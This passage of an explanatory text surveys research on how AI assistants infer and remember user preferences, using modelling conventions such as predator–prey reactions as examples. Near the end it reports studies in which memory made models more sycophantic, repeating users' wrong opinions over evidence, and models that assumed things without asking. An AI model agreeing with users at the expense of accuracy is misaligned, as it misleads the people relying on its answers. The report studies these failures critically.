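An assistant learns a preference slowly if it only counts corrections. In the earlier example comparing guessing with asking, guessing became better once the guess had a 93% chance of being right. Reaching that point takes 25 corrections with the weak default and 125 with the strong one. Asking "Should predation always add a predator?" after one or two corrections would be much faster.

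### Do language models learn this way?

In the coin experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that small open models updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Most of the error came from their starting beliefs, which favoured heads in every model. Stating the coin's bias had less effect than showing example flips. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever percentage the prompt stated, but as few as three example flips improved their predictions considerably. Although plain language had more influence than examples in Wang and colleagues' conflict tests (see the previous section), the coin results suggest that adding examples may help when a user's stated preference has no effect.

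A user's choices are harder to interpret than coin flips. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had assistants recommend one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed which one they preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and each of the 624 users weighed these features differently. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on new sets of flights.

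A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Random guessing would score 33%. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds brought no meaningful improvement. These models are now old, and current ones may learn more from each choice.

The researchers improved three smaller models by training them to copy the Bayesian program's guesses, including its mistakes. These models reached 68–76% after five rounds, compared with 53–62% for models trained on the users' true choices. The program's guesses presumably made better training data because they showed how much an assistant could reasonably infer from the evidence so far.

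A model can also learn about a user without fully using what it has learned. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The second version's internal states contained more information about users' preferences than its recommendations reflected.

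Models can also overreact. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models sometimes moved their coin predictions further towards the extremes than the evidence justified. A modelling assistant that did this might mistake one exception in a user's past work for a general preference.

The flight experiments all concern a particular user's preferences, and in the main tests the simulated users always chose the flight that suited them best. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made one of the choices random, it had no significant effect on how often the trained models matched the Bayesian program, but with three random choices they matched it less often. The users' underlying preferences never changed, whereas real modellers may change their conventions over time.

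### What memory systems remember

Many assistants now keep a memory between conversations. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these memories capture how people want an assistant to work with them, including how much it should explain and when it should ask before acting. The four simulated users, based on disguised television characters, each had 14 such preferences for work and 14 for private life. Over 99 sessions, the users revealed these preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did.

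Without any memory, the assistant chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, averaged over four language models, compared with 45.2% for random choice. A text file of notes, which the assistant read in full each time, raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched a larger memory for relevant passages stayed at about 50%. The assistant chose correctly about 99% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct preference, so the models could follow a preference, but the memory systems rarely provided it.

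In a sample of tests, the search systems supplied a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the notes file. The search systems looked for text similar to the current request and mostly returned the content of earlier tasks. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder the assistant had sent unprompted, and a search found the reminder but not the objection.

Modelling preferences may be easier for an assistant to find. In *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark about users' tastes that Li and colleagues cite, assistants with similar memory systems answered most questions correctly. A correction about wolves also resembles a new description of foxes more than an objection to reminders resembles the next appointment. But the assistant may not need to search, because a user's modelling conventions might fit on one page that it could read every time.

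### Libraries of past solutions

Some optimisation assistants already learn from earlier models. *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that practises on problems with known answers. When it gets one wrong, it keeps trying until its program reaches the recorded optimum. It then writes a lesson with a category, a condition for using it, an explanation and an example. Before saving the lesson, the system checks that it can retrieve the lesson for the same problem and that using it gives the right answer.

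With GPT-4o, this library raised average accuracy on four test sets from 54.8% to 76.4%. On two unfamiliar datasets, average accuracy rose from 65.8% to 72.1% as the number of training problems grew from 100 to 300. Removing the conditions that describe when each lesson applies reduced accuracy on the four test sets by 4.3 points, so recording them helps.

AlphaOPT learns from the answers recorded as correct in its training data, regardless of who the user is. Suppose a practice problem doesn't say whether the courier returns to the start, but the recorded answer includes the return trip. The system would save the return trip as a lesson for all users, including firms whose drivers take their vans home.

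*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agora-Opt, a system in which several teams of AI agents solve the same problem. The teams can use different language models, and they debate until their numerical results match or they run out of rounds. The system saves verified solutions and a record of how the teams resolved their disagreements, so later debates can draw on both.

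This is a good way to catch mistakes, but agreement between language models is weak evidence of what a user prefers. If all the teams learned the closed loop from the same textbooks, they will agree on it immediately. When the teams disagree because the description is ambiguous, the system could ask the user to decide and save the answer for that user. Agora-Opt would then learn preferences as well as correct solutions.

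### How learned preferences go wrong

An assistant may apply a correction too widely. For example, an assistant that applied a rule learned from P5's predator–prey model to P5's game would have made the wumpus breed. The notes file in the memory benchmark had this weakness. When a user wanted different behaviour at work and at home, the assistant got both right 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% of the time without any memory.

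AlphaOPT's method of refining conditions could help. It collects the cases where a lesson helped, where it misled the system, and where it would have helped but the system didn't retrieve it. It then tries new wordings of the lesson's condition and keeps the one that handles the most cases correctly. Suppose the condition "one creature eats another" worked for wolves, foxes and P5's hunters, but added unwanted offspring to the wumpus model and missed a description in which owls "take" voles, for a score of 3/5. The condition "a predator feeds on prey, and the model tracks predator births" would handle all five.

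Preferences also go out of date. If a user has made 20 corrections in favour of S + W → 2W, Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(21, 9). If the user then switches to S + W → W, the assistant would need 13 corrections before it switched too. Gupta and colleagues describe a version of the update that multiplies a and b by a factor below 1 before adding each new observation, so old evidence counts for less. With a factor of 0.9, six corrections are enough, but six exceptions in a row would also overturn a preference the user still holds.

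In the memory benchmark, the assistant chose correctly both before and after a change in preference only 25.4% of the time with the notes file and 11.2% without memory. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests memories that users later revise or delete. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) uses PersonaMem, a benchmark that includes questions about how preferences have changed. A modelling assistant should date each rule and keep the old version, because a user who reopens last year's model will probably want last year's convention.

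In a shared assistant, one person's habits can become everybody's default. After those 20 corrections, the assistant would start with a 70% probability for S + W → 2W when a new colleague used it. It should instead keep a separate record for each user and, when it sets the group's default, count each person once, however many corrections they make. One modeller's 20 corrections would then move the group's prior only from Beta(1, 9) to Beta(2, 9), which gives S + W → 2W a probability of 18%.

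Repeated errors can also look like preferences. Suppose the assistant writes S + W → W in ten models, and a user who can't read reactions never objects. If the assistant counts silence as approval, its belief becomes Beta(1, 19), and changing the default then takes 19 corrections. The assistant should learn only from choices that users actively make. Even those can be mistakes, such as counting births twice in every model, so it should test a proposed rule on a small example and show the user the result before saving it.

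Memory can make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models with three memory systems, using conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they read the earlier conversation itself, and the step that extracts memories from the conversation accounted for a substantial part of the increase. Extraction may drop the doubts and corrections that surrounded a belief, though this is a guess.

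*PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where the memory describes the user as an expert and the model repeats the user's clearly wrong opinion. This risk is particularly relevant to scientists. If an ecologist who always uses S + W → 2W asks whether it fits the pack's birth records, the assistant should answer from the records. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of failure, in which a model relies on a stored belief or preference when it should use evidence. One safeguard is to save conventions, such as "use mass action unless I say otherwise", but not beliefs about the system, such as "each kill produces a wolf pup".

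Most of these tests use artificial conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also used two weeks of people's real conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini, and memory profiles drawn from them. But it tested personal advice, where an answer is agreeable if it fails to mention that the user did something wrong. The effect on scientific modelling could be smaller or larger.

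### Asking before saving a rule

Users can read, correct or delete a written preference. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for storing preferences in words, and AlphaOPT's lessons are also open to inspection. A user can't inspect a convention in a model's weights in the same way.

The assistant should also ask before it saves anything. After a user has changed S + W → W to S + W → 2W in two models, the assistant could propose the rule "predation adds one predator per kill" and ask whether it applies to all ecological models, to the current project or only to these two models. The saved entry should include the user's answer, the date and the edits that prompted the question, so that anyone who later finds an odd reaction can trace its origin.

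Asking users to confirm a preference takes time, and some benchmarks would penalise it. In *PERMA*'s guidelines, the best answer uses the user's history confidently and makes no further requests. This standard is reasonable once the user has confirmed a preference, but it would discourage an assistant from checking one it has only inferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asks users to judge responses that use memory in different ways. Modellers could judge versions of a reaction network in the same way, which would show how often they want an assistant to check.

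Saving the right rule doesn't ensure that the assistant will follow it. Li and colleagues found five settings that models often failed to carry out even after choosing them correctly. Only 60% of those responses passed. Two of the settings concerned how the assistant should ask for missing information. The models mostly asked too little and made assumptions instead, so an assistant may still assume things without asking after a user saves the preference "ask me before assuming anything".
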